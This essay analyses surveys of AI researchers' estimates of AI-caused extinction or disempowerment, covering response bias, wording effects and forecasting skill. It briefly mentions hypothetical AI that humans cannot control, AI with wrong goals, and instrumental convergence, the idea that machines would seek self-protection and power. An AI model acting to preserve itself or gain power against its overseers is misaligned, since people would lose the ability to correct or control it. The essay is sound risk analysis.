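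*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) analyses answers from 111 people in a much smaller survey, which Severin Field did for a research fellowship in Cambridge. Most of those Field emailed had published at one large conference, but he also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on his own fellowship. The table also includes Grace and colleagues' summary of a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics.

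| Survey | Who could answer | Answers | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (10%) | The same | Median 10% |
| UCL | AI researchers in over 90 countries | Over 4,000 (probably about 4%) | What worries you most? | 3% named existential risk |
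| Field | Mostly conference authors, plus students, contacts and safety researchers | 111 (about 10%) | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | Authors at their conferences | 327 (5%) | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed |

The UCL survey's response rate of 4 percent is inferred from the survey's size. AI Impacts gives that rate for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53 percent larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. That comes to about 4,250 people, which matches the size of the UCL survey.

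Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a talk at Harvard University. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI existential risk, so it was not a random sample of any larger group.

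The AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Coxon was talking about these researchers, so the surveys neither confirm nor refute what he said.

### The people who didn't answer

A survey that nine out of ten people don't answer can in principle be almost as uninformative as a list of names. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 760 researchers, or about 4 percent of everyone invited, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 4 percent, if all the people who didn't reply would have given lower figures, to 96 percent, if all of them would have given figures at least that high.

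But nobody chose the respondents for their opinions, and we can calculate how uneven the response rates would have to be to distort the result. Suppose that only 20 percent of researchers give the danger a 10 percent chance or more. To make up 51 percent of the replies, they would have to be about four times as likely to answer as everyone else. If the true share were 5 percent, they would have to be about 20 times as likely. A smaller difference is easier to believe, and if they were one and a half times as likely to answer, the true share would be 41 percent.

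Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* for doubting that the bias is large. They come from the 2023 survey:

- The invitation said the topic was "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone left in disgust on meeting a question about extinction.
- Only about 10 percent said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
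- Researchers who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else.

The last of these is the strongest, because it shows that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the result. It helps less with people who refuse because they think such surveys are foolish or harmful. When AI Impacts invited people to say why they weren't taking part in 2024, only 12 answered, and two had such objections. Grace suggests that such people could be about 10 percent of nonrespondents, though she doubts it. If they were, and all of them would have given low figures, the 51 percent would fall to about 46 percent.

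AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also measured which groups were less likely to take part. Compared with researchers in general, women were about 66 percent as likely to respond, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely. The missing senior researchers may not be less worried than those who replied, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

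Grace mentions a test that would largely settle whether researchers who ignore the survey would answer differently. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50, and could offer some randomly chosen researchers far more. If the higher fee brought in many people who would otherwise not have responded, and their answers matched everyone else's, there would be little reason to worry about the rest. UCL could run the same test. Its response rate seems to be lower, so its 3 percent is at least as open to this objection as the 10 percent from AI Impacts.

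### How the wording changes the answer

The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but researchers' views probably changed only slightly. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5 or 10 percent, and a few different answers can move it from one to the other. In 2023, about 47 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, averaged over the three versions of the question. In 2024, 51 percent did, which was enough to double the median.

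Small changes of wording can also affect survey results. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and asked others how likely human inability to control AI was to cause it. The median answer was 5 percent to the general question and 10 percent to the narrower one. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The two medians are therefore inconsistent, although no individual contradicted himself, because different people answered each version.

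Changing the answer format can have a far larger effect. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. Others saw examples such as the chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical forum post.

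Some people who write "5 percent" may only mean that the chance is small, which is a problem for anyone who quotes the figure. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would surely round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give about the same figures as the rest, or slightly higher ones. Her reply seems right about researchers who write 20 or 50 percent, but less convincing about those near the median. AI Impacts could test this by having half of its next sample answer in the form "1 in X".

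The researchers surveyed may also have had different outcomes in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. Headlines tend to shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction", but a researcher might fear a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Even one person's estimates for the two kinds of outcome can differ widely. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who signed the Statement, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that we have irreversibly messed up our future by then at 46 percent.

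*If Anyone Builds It* points out that a single figure also combines a forecast about machines with a forecast about people. Two people who disagree about nearly everything that matters may both say 50 percent, one because he thinks the problem has no solution and the other because he thinks there is a solution that governments won't adopt.

Survey questions that don't ask for numbers can also be hard to interpret. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Those opinions are compatible, but each side could quote only the one that suits it. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within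 five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. One person could take "somewhat plausible" to mean a 2 percent chance and another could take it to mean 40 percent.

### How 3 percent and 10 percent can both be right

The UCL team asked researchers what worried them most, while AI Impacts asked how likely they thought extinction was. If every researcher gave extinction a 10 percent chance but worried more about fake news, AI Impacts would report a median of 10 percent and UCL would report that extinction was nobody's main worry.

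The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that many researchers do think roughly like this. In 2024, 83 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that only 46 and 43 percent said the same about two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. This was the case even though the respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent.

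The 3 percent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Another 4 percent of the answers mentioned alignment and control, or making AI do what we want. Two percent concerned superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1 percent concerned human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10 percent, or a little less if some answers fell under more than one heading. The "malicious use" category alone was still slightly larger.

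But the different questions don't explain everything. Homeowners seldom name fire as their biggest worry about their house, because fires are rare, but someone who thought the house had a 10 percent chance of burning down with the family inside would name it. So if researchers meant their 10 percent literally, we would expect more than a few of them to mention that risk first. Some may have taken the open question to be about the next few years. Others may give a probability when a survey requires one without using it in their everyday thinking. The UCL result is therefore some evidence that researchers hold their AI Impacts estimates less firmly than they appear to, but not that they think the danger is imaginary.

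Each figure is easy to misuse, and once there are enough surveys, people can pick among them as they used to pick among names. Karanam's title says the survey suggests AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat, but a question about people's *greatest* worry can't show that. *If Anyone Builds It* introduces its quotations with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 people, in which 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. When AI Impacts put the same question to nearly four times as many people in 2023, the share was 38 percent.

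### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Training in machine learning doesn't teach researchers to predict the fate of humanity. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed such researchers, call them experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and warn against treating their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

The answers give some reason to take that warning seriously. In 2024 the researchers as a group gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for every occupation the date was 2098. Those dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

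Their forecast for machines doing every task has also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. They seem to keep being surprised by how fast AI improves. But three moves in the same direction would happen by luck one time in four, and of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, researchers later moved 15 to later dates.

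It would be better to score the forecasts against what happened. In 2023, researchers judged that 33 of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Proving publishable mathematical theorems was one of the few they expected to take longer. By September 2026, according to the L.A. Times, people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so that forecast seems to have been too slow. One task is too few to judge the researchers' accuracy, but the other 38 can be scored over time. If researchers are well calibrated, about half of the tasks to which they gave an even chance by 2028 should be feasible by then.

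The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is designed for this kind of scoring. It repeatedly asks the same experts for forecasts, mostly about outcomes that can be checked. For example, the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to remain close to 7 percent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040. The median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. But the panel hasn't replaced the extinction surveys. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute said that it usually studies risks in separate projects, and promised to add some questions about risk to the panel later.

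For one of those separate projects, the Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. In that 2022 survey, the median answer was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

If track records are the best evidence a layperson can get, the superforecasters deserve to be taken seriously. But they earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Their figure also leaves out disempowerment and everything after 2100, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent from AI Impacts.

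Even a perfect record of predicting the speed of AI progress would only partly help in judging the danger. If AI researchers expect machines to improve too slowly, we may have less time to prepare than they think. But this wouldn't show that they underestimate the danger, which depends on what the machines will do and how people respond.

Grace makes two points in defence of asking researchers anyway. People used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried, and even very uncertain answers refute that. Governments also have to guess about the future when deciding whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well hear from people who know something about it. The first point is right, though the Statement would have been enough to refute the claim. The second is a good reason to collect AI researchers' guesses alongside other people's, but it isn't a reason to give either group's guesses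 more weight.

Field offers a different reason for discounting some of them, suggesting that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. In his sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that protecting themselves and gaining power would be useful to machines with quite different goals. The less people knew about it, the more they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated.

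However, familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Causation could run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also recruited safety researchers from his own fellowship, which would strengthen the pattern. A sceptic could reply that people can reasonably dismiss an idea without knowing its technical terms, as most astronomers do with astrology.

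### What the disagreement itself might mean

Yudkowsky and Soares see the division among experts as a bad sign in itself, and they don't rest their case on the number who are worried. Engineers in a mature field don't normally disagree about whether a machine will kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe.

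A field's immaturity usually makes a disaster less likely. Physicists who were still arguing about the structure of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb by accident. But AI companies can build a system without fully understanding it, because they train it on examples and find out afterwards what it can do. The website concludes that expert disagreement is, at the very least, not evidence that things are fine.

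That conclusion is reasonable as far as it goes. Pointing out that you wouldn't board a plane on those terms is a good answer to someone who says "the experts are divided, so we needn't worry". The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less fair, because its scientists largely understood the physics of their weapon, whereas today's researchers are arguing about machines that don't exist yet. A closer comparison would be with 1933, when Rutherford dismissed the idea of practical atomic energy and Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Szilard turned out to be right, but experts also disagree about future technologies that come to nothing. We should expect disagreement about almost any invention decades ahead, dangerous or not, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

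Sceptics read the same division differently. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng says today's fear of AI feels to him like the one that Musk, Gates and Hawking spread about ten years ago, though he concedes that prominent scientists now share it. Karanam thinks the answers to the UCL survey show researchers treating AI as a normal technology, whose harms depend on who uses it and how. On this view, the warnings come from a conspicuous minority, and most of the field is thinking about more ordinary problems.

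The surveys fit neither account very well. If researchers saw AI as just another technology, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable would not be 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down AI research at once, but most researchers don't seem to react to their own estimate that way. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose slower than now, 29 percent chose the current speed, and 34 percent chose faster.
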